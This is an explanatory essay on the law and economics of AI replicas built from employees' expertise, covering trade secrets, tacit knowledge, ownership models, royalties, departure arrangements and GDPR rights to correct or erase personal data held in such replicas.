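Secrecy is also easy to lose. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a federal court in California dismissed a trade secret claim in January 2026 because the plaintiff had developed her alleged secrets in ChatGPT and so had disclosed them to OpenAI. The terms of use gave her ownership of the outputs, but the court treated ownership and secrecy as separate requirements. Tishler advises companies to use business accounts, whose terms usually forbid the supplier to train on the customer's material. An employee could also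 destroy the trade secret protection for Ana's skill file by uploading it to a public gallery.

The answers probably have no copyright in the US because they have no human author. The usual supplier terms give the customer whatever rights exist. The employer holds the log and can keep it confidential. In the UK, Ana could object if the company passed the answers off as her own writing, because the 1988 Act forbids false attribution of a literary work. The politician Alan Clark used this right in 1998 against a newspaper's spoof of his diaries. Ana keeps the publicity and personality rights in her name and voice that already limit "Ask Ana".

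### Knowing more than one can tell

Ana's tacit knowledge is the most valuable thing she has, but it appears in none of these categories. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described this kind of knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the fact that people know more than they can tell. For example, people can recognise a friend's face among thousands, but almost nobody can explain how.

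Polanyi considered the objection that a better method would get the knowledge out. Police had begun to have witnesses assemble a face from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He accepted that this communicated a great deal, but witnesses could use the pictures only by matching them to a remembered face, and they couldn't explain how they did the matching. Similarly, an interviewer can draw out dozens of Ana's rules about pumps, but not her ability to hear a noise and know which rule applies.

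He also explained why. A blind man exploring a pavement with a stick attends to the kerb, not to the pressure on his palm, although he knows the kerb only through that pressure. If he attends to his palm, he loses track of the kerb. Likewise, an expert who has to describe details she normally relies on without attending to them may give a tidy explanation that doesn't quite match what she does.

Older software could use only rules that somebody had written down, but machine learning can learn from examples a pattern that nobody has put into words. The MIT economist David Autor uses Polanyi's remark to mark this difference in his lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics* (2026). The best workplace evidence comes from customer support. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 5,000 support workers were given an assistant trained on conversations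 that successful colleagues had handled. Productivity rose by 15 per cent on average, and most among novices. The assistant pooled the know-how of many workers in a fairly repetitive job, so the result is weak evidence about copying one engineer, but it does show a company moving know-how between people without anyone having to state it.

Ana never had a property right in her tacit knowledge, but she didn't need one because nobody could take it without her. Cullen and colleagues write that firms used to have to "rent" expertise by employing people year after year.

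### The general skill and knowledge rule

The law does protect Ana's freedom to use what she knows. The main American statement of this rule is in the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a 1995 summary of case law by the American Law Institute. A former employer can't claim an employee's general skill, knowledge, training and experience as a trade secret, even if the employer paid for the training. The employer has to prove that the information goes beyond these. Courts consider whether it is special to the business or common in the industry, how much the employer and employee each contributed to it, whether competitors have tried and failed to work it out, and whether the employee took documents.

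Courts in all fifty states accept that a worker's general knowledge, skill and experience are not the employer's trade secrets, as Hrdy (2019) shows in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*. This principle is hard to reconcile with the rule that employers may teach trade secrets to staff and keep the protection if they take reasonable precautions, because the same training can produce both a company secret and a worker's experience.

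Taking information only in memory helps an employee's defence but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Murphy (2023), in *Can't Get It out of My Head*, criticises courts for not separating information people memorised on purpose from information they couldn't forget. He uses cognitive science to argue that in many cases people shouldn't be liable for the second kind.

The leading English case, *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), is about a sales manager whose company sold fresh chicken from refrigerated vans. He left, started a rival van business and used what he knew about customers, routes and prices. The company sued and lost. While people are employed, they must respect the confidentiality of a wide range of business information. Once they leave, without a contract term that goes further, the law protects only trade secrets and material of similar sensitivity. According to the case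 summary *Nature of Confidentiality in Information*, judges should consider:

- the nature of the job
- the nature of the information
- whether the employer impressed its confidentiality on the employee
- whether it can be easily isolated from information the employee is free to use

A year later, in *Roger Bullivant Ltd v Ellis*, the Court of Appeal dealt with a man who had taken a copy of his employer's card index of customers. Lord Justice Nourse explained that former employees may use ordinary confidential information only so far as it is "inevitably carried away in the employee's head", which the card index was not. The man could have used the same customers' names if he had merely remembered them, provided he hadn't memorised the list for that purpose.

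Employers can limit this freedom by contract. NIPC Law's *Confidential Information and Restraint of Trade* (2007) reports *Thomas v Farr*, in which the Court of Appeal accepted that people should be able to take their acquired skill to new employers but upheld a clause that kept a former company chairman out of his field for a year.

Under Article 1(3), the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive gives no grounds for limiting employees' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment".

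### From the head to the file

These rules developed when know-how stayed in people's heads unless they carried out paper. Distillation writes it down for the company. Imagine that Ana's skill file contains three rules:

1. Check the seal before you open an old pump.
2. If the vibration fades as the pump warms up, check the alignment before you replace the bearing.
3. Pump 7 trips when operators flush the north line, because of a modification in 2014.

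An employer's lawyer could argue that the file turns all of this into company property. The company keeps it behind a password, and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. Each rule is now on its own line and easy to isolate, which was one of the considerations in *Faccenda*. According to *How Can a Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs?* (Murphy, 2021), the Restatement also gives employers ownership of valuable information that results from an employee's assigned duties, even if it came from personal skill. If the company assigned Ana to sit for the interviews, the rules are arguably the product of that assignment.

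The argument looks weaker when we consider each rule separately. Rule 1 is in every textbook, so a password doesn't make it secret. Rule 3 was the plant's confidential information before anyone interviewed Ana. Only rule 2 is in dispute. Ana worked it out over thirty years, perhaps partly with other employers, and she knows it from experience rather than from the file. Whether the general skill rule applies depends on the kind of knowledge, and storing a copy on a server doesn't change that. The company could sue a contractor who stole the folder, but it shouldn't be able to stop Ana from using rule 2 for her next client.

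Writing the rules down could still hurt her, or more likely Ben, who has decades of work ahead of him. Suppose Ben goes to a competitor and it interviews him for a replica. The two files will match in many places because both record what Ben knows, but his old employer could present the match as evidence of copying, and he would have to pay a lawyer to explain it. Stamping every page "confidential" would also help the old employer, since courts consider whether a company stressed confidentiality. A sentence in the interview agreement would prevent most of this: "Nothing in these files limits your use, anywhere, of your general skill and experience, including methods that the files describe." He should also leave without a copy of the file, however much of it is his own thinking, because of what happened to the man with the card index.

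The company can own the file while the person remains free to use the know-how, which partly answers the puzzle. But the general skill rule gives Ana no way to stop her employer from also using rule 2 after she has gone. Ekelhart and colleagues illustrate the loss with a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. A man called Otto, whose memory is failing, relies on a notebook so completely that it works as part of his mind. Otto owns his notebook, but the notes, examples and corrections that a worker builds up inside an employer's AI assistant stay with the employer when the worker leaves.

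### The "rights mirage"

In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, Yang Chen (2026), a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, finds the same gap in every area of law an employee might turn to. He calls it a "rights mirage", the appearance of legal protection without meaningful control. Privacy law covers only narrow kinds of intrusive collection, and data protection is patchy. Copyright and trade secret law often favour the employer. The right of publicity rarely covers how an ordinary person works, and contract law counts an employee's agreement as formal consent despite unequal bargaining power. Chen proposes notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation and collective governance rather than a ban on distillation.

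This describes the position of most American employees accurately, but it fits Europe less well. An engineer in Germany can object to the processing of her emails, and her works council can hold up the whole system until it agrees terms. These are real powers, and Chen himself calls data protection uneven.

He also judges the general skill rule by a purpose it never had. The rule exists so that people can change employers, and it still lets them. It would be a mirage only for someone who expected it to give them control over the employer's copy.

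Almost nobody has yet sued over an employee replica, so the claim that these rights disappear is a forecast about what judges will do. In the Lovo case, a judge let a publicity claim over cloned voices go ahead under a New York law more than a century old, which suggests that such statutes can cover new technology. There is also still little evidence for Chen's warning that distillation will hurt firms by making workers resentful and leading them to hoard knowledge.

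### Who ought to own it

Many people, including workers, think the company should own everything. Cullen and colleagues asked a group of US employees whether their employer, having paid for their work, should have the rights to it, including by-products such as recordings of how they do it. Half agreed and 14 per cent disagreed. The company also pays for the pumps, the training and the mistakes. The weakness of this view is that wages were set for a job that ended when the person left, without accounting for a copy that would keep working.

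Others think the know-how belongs to the individual, who should be able to rent it out. Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work* warns that skills will become centralised commodities unless people can assert some ownership over the blueprint of their talent. Murphy (2021) would extend the general skill rule to everything employees themselves create at work, so that they could take it with them when they left, even in electronic form, while employers kept their patents and registered copyrights. He cites an Ohio court that in 1902 thought it natural that "a man shall have the benefit of all his intelligent thought" unless he had contracted to sell it. Murphy concedes that vaccine researchers are a hard case, because companies hire them to invent and may pay them enough to compensate for what they give up.

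A bigger problem for individual ownership is that expertise is rarely one person's work. Ekelhart and colleagues describe a support worker who corrects an AI's reply by granting a customer a hardship exception. A quality team reviews the correction and makes it a model answer. The system then uses it to tune an adapter, which becomes part of the next version of the assistant. The worker supplied the judgement, the employer supplied the policy and colleagues approved the result.

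Sharing the proceeds avoids having to choose a single owner. In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for a "data dividend" that would give residents part of what technology companies earn from their data, though no law followed. Superhuman's plan to give experts a share of revenue is a private version of this idea. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among its nine policy directions.

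Paying royalties requires knowing whose contribution earned the money. According to Ekelhart and colleagues, tracing a contribution is usually possible for stored copies, harder for summaries that merge several sources, approximate and contested for tuned parameters, and very hard for later models built from earlier ones. They recommend recording, when each item enters the system, who contributed it, for what purpose and under what confidentiality. A fixed fee is simpler where nobody has kept such records.

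The remaining position is that nobody should own know-how. Copyright law already leaves methods unowned, and trades have always advanced by copying. In *The Enclosure of the Mind*, Timcke objects from the left to the opposite trend, in which companies detach knowledge from the people who have it and turn it into infrastructure they can charge rent on. Free methods would help the young engineer who learns from Ana's papers, but unless the computers are also free, most of the gain goes to whoever owns them.

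### What happens when each worker sells

Cullen and colleagues, economists at Harvard and MIT, compare these arrangements in a formal model with one firm, several workers and two periods. In the first period, workers do their jobs and decide how much of their knowledge to reveal. The firm can't write a contract for knowledge it doesn't know they have. Whatever they reveal trains an AI that can fill any empty position in the second period. Workers' data are substitutes, so each person's records add less when the firm already has other people's. In both periods the firm bargains over wages, and each worker gets a fixed share of the gain from reaching an agreement.

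This example illustrates the result with invented figures. Three equally skilled engineers each produce 100 a year, the worker's share is half, and one engineer's full records are enough to train the AI as well as possible. The table gives each engineer's wage in the second period for an AI that produces 80 in an empty position and for one that produces 120.

| Who controls the work data | Wage, AI produces 80 | Wage, AI produces 120 |
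|---|---|---|
| Nobody collects it, so there is no AI | 50 | 50 |
| The firm, and the engineers reveal everything | 10 | 0 |
| Each engineer individually | 10 | 0 |
| The engineers jointly | 50 | 60 |

Without AI, the firm loses 100 if it fails to hire Ben, and he gets half of that. When the firm owns an AI that produces 80, losing Ben costs it only 20, so he gets 10. Workers who expect this hold back knowledge in the first period. In the extreme case, where they lose nothing by hiding knowledge, they reveal none, so there is no useful AI and the first period's output is lost too. The firm and every worker end up worse off than if AI had never existed.

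Individual ownership removes the reason to hide, because Ben can now refuse to let the firm use his data. But refusing gives him little bargaining power, because the other two engineers' records train the same AI and losing Ben still costs the firm only 20. Each engineer who sells weakens the others' bargaining position, and none of them has a reason to take that into account. Under joint ownership, the firm has no engineers and no data if the talks fail, so the engineers get half of everything, including whatever the AI adds.

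Workers seem to prefer individual ownership, although in the model they benefit less from it than from collective ownership. Among people who had watched a video about employers training AI on work records, roughly two-thirds liked individual ownership (the draft's text gives 70 per cent and its chart 64) and 46 per cent liked collective ownership.

The assumption that workers withhold knowledge has some support. In a survey experiment with 1,039 US workers in early 2025, the video raised a measure of unwillingness to share by 35 per cent, though this recorded only what people said they would do. A later version offered a $10 bonus for letting an AI train on people's past survey answers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that 41 per cent of those who saw the video turned the bonus down, against 25 per cent of the others. The bonus was small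 compared with the value of a career, but those who refused it gave up real money.

The model assumes that workers have nowhere else to go and that the union has no internal quarrels. The 2025 draft is also labelled preliminary and incomplete. Its result for individual ownership is harshest when workers are interchangeable, but replicas are most attractive for people who are hard to replace. If Ana is the only person who understands the older pumps, no colleague's records can replace hers, and she could do well by bargaining alone.

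Her case also raises a problem the model leaves out. She is retiring, so she has no future wage to protect and little reason to hold anything back. That makes her the easiest person to sign up, but her replica could still lower the pay Ben can ask for next year. She can't consent to that loss for him, so the employer should negotiate the replica's effect on pay and staffing with the union.

### Ana's ownership table

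Before they sign, Ana should go through the distilled items and mark which are the plant's, which are common knowledge and which are hers. The agreement can then deal with each group. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) similarly asked workers to review material derived from their own work, which gives a better idea of what they would release than asking them in general terms.

| Part | Holder if nobody signs anything | What Ana and her employer could sign |
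|---|---|---|
| Sound recordings | The employer, or partly an outside builder | The employer owns them, gets a written transfer from the builder and uses them only for the replica. Ana receives copies. |
| Her words in the transcripts | Probably the employer for sessions before she retires, and Ana for later ones | Ana owns all her answers and licenses them to the employer for the two-year term. |
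| Work emails and reports | The employer, except for messages from outsiders | No change in ownership. |
| Published papers | Ana or the journal | The copyright owner licenses any long passages. |
| Distilled rules | Nobody owns the methods. The employer can protect the file as a trade secret. | The employer keeps facts about its own plant. Both sides may use everything else, for good. |
| Tuned parameters | The employer or its AI supplier, depending on their contract | Ana gets an adapter of her own, separate from her colleagues'. The employer may not sell it or train other models on it. |
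| Answers | In the US, probably nobody has copyright. The employer controls the log. | The employer keeps the log confidential. |
| Name and voice | Ana | She licenses her name for the agreed uses only, and the licence ends when the replica does. Her voice is not included. |

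## When the expert leaves the job or retires

A software engineer at Baidu spent his last week at the company building a replica of himself, so he knew what had gone into it. Colleagues could still message it after he left. He estimated that it covered 90 per cent of his work, but the rest may include the hard cases that people used to bring to him. The replica of Xiao Yu, the human resources specialist, could handle only simple instructions, according to a colleague quoted by City News Service.

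Luo and colleagues report that a company used AI to clone the voice of a former video editor, whom they call Li Yao, without her involvement, and was using it in new material. She had worked on several voice-over projects there before resigning. Nearly a year after she left, former coworkers told her that advertisements shown in the company's review meetings still used her voice.

She now spends evenings scrolling through short video advertisements for anything that sounds like her. When she finds one, she takes screenshots, records it and reports it to the platform, but new versions soon replace the deleted ones. The lawyer Yu Zehui says many companies will not admit to training a model on a particular employee's data. Former employees can't look inside the company's systems, so they have to argue from what the software produces.

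Ana would find it even harder than Li to prove anything, because strangers can hear Li's voice in public, while a text replica might be open only to engineers at two plants. She therefore needs to find out what exists, and get limits on it in writing, while she still works at the company. According to Yu, a contract clause saying that work products belong to the company does not by itself allow unlimited AI training on an employee's personal information. Song Xiaoran, the Beijing lawyer quoted by Caixin Global, says employees can have their data anonymised, restrict its use after they resign and forbid commercial use of their behavioural traits.

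### Campbell Soup's cooker expert

In the 1980s, companies were already building software, called expert systems, from the knowledge of retiring experts. Time's *How to Clone an Expert*, a report on a 1985 conference, defined these systems as capturing the knowledge and rules of thumb of "a particular human expert". One of the best known was based on Aldo Cimino, who was retiring from the Campbell Soup Company after 44 years. According to Oravec's *Canning Knowledge*, the company reportedly meant to replace him with the system instead of training apprentices.

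Oravec describes the system as a way to judge how long to cook the soup. An exhibition text from the time, The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems*, describes a different task. Campbell and the electronics company Texas Instruments built the "Cooker Advisor" to diagnose faults in the machines that sterilise the food inside the cans. The text includes one of its rules, which in plainer English runs roughly as follows:

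> If the temperature is wrong at the intermediate cooling spray, and the air signals into and out of controller TIC-30 are correct, and valve TCV-30 is not open, then the valve is not working properly. Check the instrumentation and the air signal.

The program worked backwards from a possible conclusion, such as a faulty valve, and checked whether the conditions for it held. The museum explains that developers got such rules by talking to experts and writing down their reasoning explicitly. An expert who simply knew that the valve was stuck would have had to name every condition that led him to that conclusion.

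The museum's collection also includes the August 1986 issue of the trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies*, which listed 138 systems in commercial use. It classified the Cooker Advisor as a small system, with 50 to 500 rules, for internal use. The entry gives the owner, a telephone number at Texas Instruments and the software used to build the system. Neither the entry nor the exhibition text names Cimino or says whether he received anything beyond his wages.

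The Cooker Advisor covered one type of machine, so it can only have held a small part of what Cimino had learned in 44 years. It may still have been useful during a breakdown. But somebody had to rewrite the program whenever the cookers changed, whereas an apprentice would have gone on learning after he left.

### The choices at departure

Switching the replica off is the right choice if few people use it, if the successor is ready, or if the employer has dismissed the expert. Nobody has to keep it accurate, and the expert does not have to search for it later. The employer can test this choice by turning the replica off for two weeks while Ana still works there. The engineers ask her instead, and a colleague writes down each question. If the manuals answer all but three of the questions, the plant needs to add three pages to them and can do without the replica.

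Keeping Ana's working rules without her name or manner suits most employers better. The plant keeps what it needs, and the engineers can correct a rule without attributing the change to Ana. They can build and maintain much of such a system themselves with some help from specialists. At the chemical company Du Pont, according to the 1986 newsletter, staff built small systems for problems they would otherwise have handled with memos and documentation, and the company's AI group helped them define each task and provided the software. Du Pont had about 20 such systems in use and was adding four or five a month. Oravec criticises the Campbell approach for treating expertise as something an individual has, and contrasts it with shared knowledge like that later built in wikis.

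Deleting the name may not be enough to make the rules anonymous. If Ana always told people to "listen before you touch anything", her colleagues will recognise the phrase. To check for this, someone can show ten answers to three engineers and ask whom they sound like. If Ana wants credit, a line can name her as a source.

A named replica with a fixed end date makes sense while a successor is learning. New engineers may trust a familiar name, and their questions are still mostly about equipment the expert worked on. The end date should match an event on the plant's calendar, such as the successor's second annual shutdown. "For as long as it is useful" is a bad term because nobody is responsible for deciding when the replica stops being useful. The software should also cut off access automatically on the end date, so that continued use requires a new agreement.

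The employer can also license the replica from Ana and pay her as a consultant to review its answers, correct outdated material and take the questions it can't handle. This costs more than the other choices, but it is the only one in which the named expert is still doing the work. The arrangement depends on Ana wanting to work after retirement, and Ben couldn't do it if he had joined a competitor. Ana couldn't offer the same replica to other clients, because it contains facts about her old plant that belong to the employer. She would need another one, built from her general methods.

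### Why a replica loses value

Suppose the plant replaces some of its old pumps with magnetic-drive pumps, which have no shaft seal. A technician who asks about a leak in one of them and is told that Ana would check the seal first will notice the mistake. Other changes are harder to notice. If the plant reverses the 2014 modification, the rule about pump 7 will still sound sensible but will be false. Cimino's rule had the same weakness because it depended on one particular valve.

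Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noticed that systems built for a single task often did not state the limits of their knowledge. An engineer in Ana's position knows that she hasn't seen the new pumps and would say so, but a replica needs that limit in writing. If each stored item has a date, as in Cervera's design, the builder can check it against the plant's equipment register. If someone has modified a pump since Ana last spoke about it, the software can withhold her advice or put a warning above it.

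A replica that works well also loses value, because engineers learn the common answers and stop asking for them. The remaining questions are unusual ones that Ana may never have faced. General models also improve, so her material adds less to what they already offer. The employer can check this each year by repeating the trial with new questions, and should retire the replica if it no longer beats the general model. Engineers who know the current equipment should judge the answers, since Ana's own answers may be out of date too.

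Someone has to update the replica after the expert leaves, and it then gives that person's judgement as well as the expert's. Imagine that Ben corrects 60 of the replica's 150 rules in the two years after Ana leaves. Even if all his corrections are right, a technician who reads that "Ana would probably replace the bearing" may be getting Ben's advice, and Ana may disagree with it. In that case, Ana also gets credit for Ben's work.

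The plant can avoid this by letting only Ana add or reword rules under her name. Anyone responsible for the equipment may still remove or suspend one, so that a dangerous answer can be stopped without waiting for her. Ben's new rules go into the team's guide under his name or the team's. If Ana no longer wants to review anything, the plant should move the rules that still work into the guide and close the replica.

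### Royalties or a single payment

Inside the plant, nobody pays for a question, so an annual fee is the simplest way to pay Ana. An outside company may offer her a share of its sales. Suppose the maker of "Ask Ana" comes back after she retires and this time asks for her permission. It proposes a replica built only from her papers and general methods, on these assumptions:

- Customers ask 20,000 paid questions in the first year.
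- Each question costs $3, so the company takes $60,000.
- Ana receives 15 per cent of that, which is $9,000.
- Use falls by 30 per cent every year, for the reasons given above.

| Year | Paid questions | Ana's royalty | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| 2 | 14,000 | $6,300 | $15,300 |
| 3 | 9,800 | $4,410 | $19,710 |
| 4 | 6,860 | $3,087 | $22,797 |
| 5 | 4,802 | $2,161 | $24,958 |

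Each year's royalty is 0.7 times the last, so the total approaches but never exceeds $9,000 ÷ 0.3 = $30,000. A single $50,000 payment is therefore worth more to her, even before counting the advantage of having the money early.

The result depends mostly on how fast use falls. If it fell by 18 per cent a year, the royalties would add up to $50,000 ($9,000 ÷ 0.18), but only over many years. At 10 per cent, they would overtake the single payment in the eighth year and approach $90,000. With the 30 per cent fall, Ana would need a royalty of 25 per cent to match the single payment.

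She should also ask why a company would pay $50,000 when royalties would cost it $30,000. It may expect more customers than it has told her about. It may also want wider rights, such as a permanent licence or permission to train other models, which could be worth far more than the $20,000 difference.

To keep her free to withdraw, the company could instead pay her $10,000 a year for five years, regardless of sales, and stop paying if she ends the licence. Each payment would be larger than that year's royalty.

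A royalty requires a reliable count of questions, so the contract should let the expert inspect the log. Wang Tianyu, a labour law scholar, told Luo and colleagues that employees should similarly share in the value of their extracted skills through "data dividends", and that the law should entitle them to pay for each recorded instance of their work with a machine.

### Competing with one's own replica

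If the replica takes work from Ana, she gains less than the $9,000. Suppose she advises small firms at $150 an hour, and "Ask Ana" replaces 30 hours of that work in its first year. She loses $4,500, half her royalty. The replica might also bring her clients, particularly if it offers to pass difficult questions on to her. She can check by asking new clients how they heard of her, and she should have the right to end the licence if too few came through the replica.

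Competition could hurt Ben much more. If he leaves at 40 and offers his services to his old plant, the manager can compare his daily rate with the cost of running a replica, which is almost nothing. The old employer might also name him in a bid for a contract that his new employer wants.

Employers often ask departing staff not to compete for a time, and an employee can ask for the same promise about the replica. Ben's old employer would agree to use his replica only at its own sites, keep his name out of bids and advertising, and not sell or lend the replica to anyone in the trade. Ben could still advise anyone he liked and build another replica, as long as he kept the old plant's secrets out of both. Ana should likewise refuse any licence that makes "Ask Ana" the only way for customers to get her advice.

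### Who answers for its mistakes

While Ana is an employee, her employer normally answers to outsiders for her mistakes at work. After she leaves, the company running the replica should answer for what it produces. A Canadian tribunal took this approach in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

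That case concerned a company's own chatbot, which carried no expert's name. Ana's position depends on what she does after leaving. If she only lets the employer keep using her name until the end date, she has given no advice on the night's breakdown, though an injured technician's lawyer might still write to her. If the employer pays her to approve answers, she is giving professional advice and could be liable for a careless approval. She then needs the employer's promise to pay any claims, along with either her own insurance or written confirmation that the employer's policy covers her.

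The Baidu engineer's colleagues could message his replica, but an expert who has left can't see a wrong answer and withdraw it. The employer should also name a current engineer at the plant who receives every complaint and can switch the replica off at once, without asking a manager. The log should record which version of the rules and which model produced each answer. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a mistake came from Ana's advice, a later edit or the software.

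### Departure checklist

Ana and her employer can start on this list about three months before her last day.

- List every replica, skill file, voice clone, adapter and test copy that draws on her material, including those her colleagues made. Give her the list, with the name of whoever holds each one.
- Turn the replica off for two weeks and write down what the engineers ask her.
- Choose whether to switch it off, keep only the rules, keep it under her name until a fixed date, or license it from her. Put the choice in writing.
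- Set the end date in the software as well as in the contract.
- Move the plant's own facts and the shared methods into the team's guide, with credit if she wants it.
- Change her entry in the messaging system so that it says she has left and that software writes the replies. New staff may never have met her.
- Name the engineer who can switch the replica off, and give Ana that person's contact details and a deputy's.
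- Agree who may remove rules and who may add them.
- Settle her fee, the promise not to compete through the replica, and insurance for any reviewing she does.
- Give her copies of the signed agreements and of the recordings she is entitled to keep. She should take no other company files.
- Put a yearly test in the calendar, and send her the result together with written confirmation of where the replica is still in use.

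## Correcting or erasing a replica

Fourteen months after launch, the plant receives two requests about Ana's replica. Ana no longer recognises her own judgement in the monthly sample of its answers she is sent, and she wants to withdraw. Marek, a fitter who used to work with her, has heard that the replica tells young engineers about a part he once fitted wrongly, and he wants that to stop. Ana can rely on the terms she signed. Marek signed nothing, so he can rely only on the law, as Ana would have to if a builder had made her replica without asking her.

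### The rights in the GDPR

In the EU, their rights come from Articles 16 to 20 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. Article 17 obliges the organisation that controls the data to erase it without undue delay on any of six grounds. Four of them could apply to a replica:

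- The organisation no longer needs the data for the original purpose, perhaps because the plant has scrapped the old pumps.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal ground.
- The person objects, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.
- The organisation processed the data unlawfully, for example because it never had a legal ground.

Ana withdraws her consent, so the plant must erase what it holds for the replica. It can keep her original emails because it holds them separately as ordinary business records. Marek never consented. The plant relied on its legitimate interests to use his data, so he objects. The plant would then have to explain why engineers need to know who fitted the part, which is difficult when the lesson is about the part.

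Under the exceptions in Article 17, an organisation may keep data only as far as it needs them for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty, public health, legal claims, or archives and research that erasure would seriously harm. If a technician sues over one night's breakdown, the plant can keep that night's log, but the lawsuit doesn't entitle it to keep the replica running.

Erasure is sometimes the wrong first request. If Li Yao's old company had deleted everything on the day she complained about her cloned voice, it would have deleted her evidence too. Under Article 18, someone in her position in Europe could ask the company to keep the data but stop using them, either because the use was unlawful or because she needed the data for a claim. She could ask for erasure once the dispute was over. Before erasure, Ana might also want a machine-readable copy of the data she provided.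 Article 20 gives her that right because the replica is based on her consent.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office expects organisations to answer an erasure request within a month, though they can extend the time in some circumstances. Its *Right to erasure* includes a checklist for handling requests. Organisations should be ready to record spoken requests, so Marek could ask the plant manager in the canteen.

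### Whether a distilled rule is personal data

These rights cover only personal data. Recordings of Ana are clearly personal data, but the plant's lawyer could argue that a rule such as "check the seal before you open an old pump" is not, because it is about pumps rather than about her.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar argument in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book exam four times and asked the accountancy institute for all the data it held on him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish regulator agreed that a script was not personal data. The court disagreed, holding that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's answers showed what he knew and, in some cases, his "intellect, thought processes, and judgment".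 The institute had collected them to assess him, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data as well as the examiner's, since one text can relate to several people.

In September 2025 the court went further in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. The Board had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments and passed some of them, without names, to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person whose thinking it expresses, so regulators don't need to examine its content, purpose and effect separately. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker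 Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the regulation's definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's.

The content of Ana's replica resembles that of Nowak's exam because it records how she judges a fault, so "Ana would replace the bearing only after checking the alignment" is almost certainly her personal data. The lawyer's best reply is an earlier ruling, *YS and Others* (2014), where the court decided that the legal analysis in an official's note about a residence permit was not in itself the applicant's personal data. A rule in the team's guide with no name, date or source attached is similar to that analysis, since it describes what a pump does. But no court appears to have decided when a distilled rule stops being about the person it came from.

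A rule is probably Ana's personal data for as long as someone can reasonably trace it to her. Crediting her therefore has a drawback for the plant, because the line "from an interview with Ana, 2026" makes the rule personal data. If she withdraws, the plant can usually comply by removing the credit, provided her colleagues wouldn't still recognise the rule as hers.

The Board's case also showed that data without names may be personal data for one company and not for another. Suppose the plant sends Ana's rules to a software supplier under the label "Engineer 7". If the supplier has no realistic way to identify her, the rules may not be personal data for the supplier. They are still personal data for the plant, which must tell Ana about the supplier when it collects her data.

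In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition as part of its Digital Omnibus package. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a draft of 20 February 2026 from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the new wording. The Council also deleted a power for the Commission to specify when removing identifiers takes data outside the GDPR, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supported both changes and objected to leaving the law's scope to the body that enforces it.

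The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the definition could change again. Ana would keep her rights against the plant under either version, because the plant knows who she is.

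### What counts as a mistake

Nowak could not use data protection law to improve his answers after the exam. The court reasoned that accuracy depends on why the data was collected. An exam records what a candidate knew on the day, and a wrong answer records that accurately. He could have asked for a correction if the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts or if the comments had misreported the examiner's opinion.

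The same reasoning separates several complaints Ana might make:

| Ana's complaint | Can she have it corrected? |
|---|---|
| "The transcript has me saying 'open the valve'. I said 'don't open the valve'." | Yes. The transcript should record what she said. |
| "I did say that in 2026, but I was wrong." | The transcript stays as it is, and she can add a statement. The replica shouldn't go on presenting it as her current advice. |
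| "Ben wrote that rule and it has my name on it." | Yes. This is the equivalent of mixing up two exam scripts. |
| "The replica told someone I would replace the bearing. I wouldn't." | Probably, if the answer reads as a fact about her. It is harder if the software called it a guess. |

While the plant checks a disputed item, Ana can ask it to stop using that item. The log in COLLEAGUE.SKILL records the wrong behaviour beside the right one, so a false statement about Ana would stay in the log even after it was corrected. After each correction, someone should check whether the log still needs the old wording.

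### Personal data inside a model

In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) answered the Irish regulator's question about whether a model trained on personal data can itself contain personal data. The opinion guides national regulators, but courts can depart from it.

The EDPB found that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even in a form that looks nothing like the original. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody could extract their personal data from the parameters, and that the model could reveal it in answer to a question, whether or not the user meant to obtain it. Regulators should consider every means of obtaining the data that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and should normally expect to examine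 these risks closely.

That case-by-case test is for models not designed to provide information about the people in their training data. The EDPB treated models that are designed to do so as never anonymous, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice. An adapter tuned to answer as Ana closely resembles that example, as does a shared model that answers as whichever of 200 experts the user names. A pooled tool that names nobody might pass as anonymous, but its builder would have to show that it doesn't reveal anyone's data.

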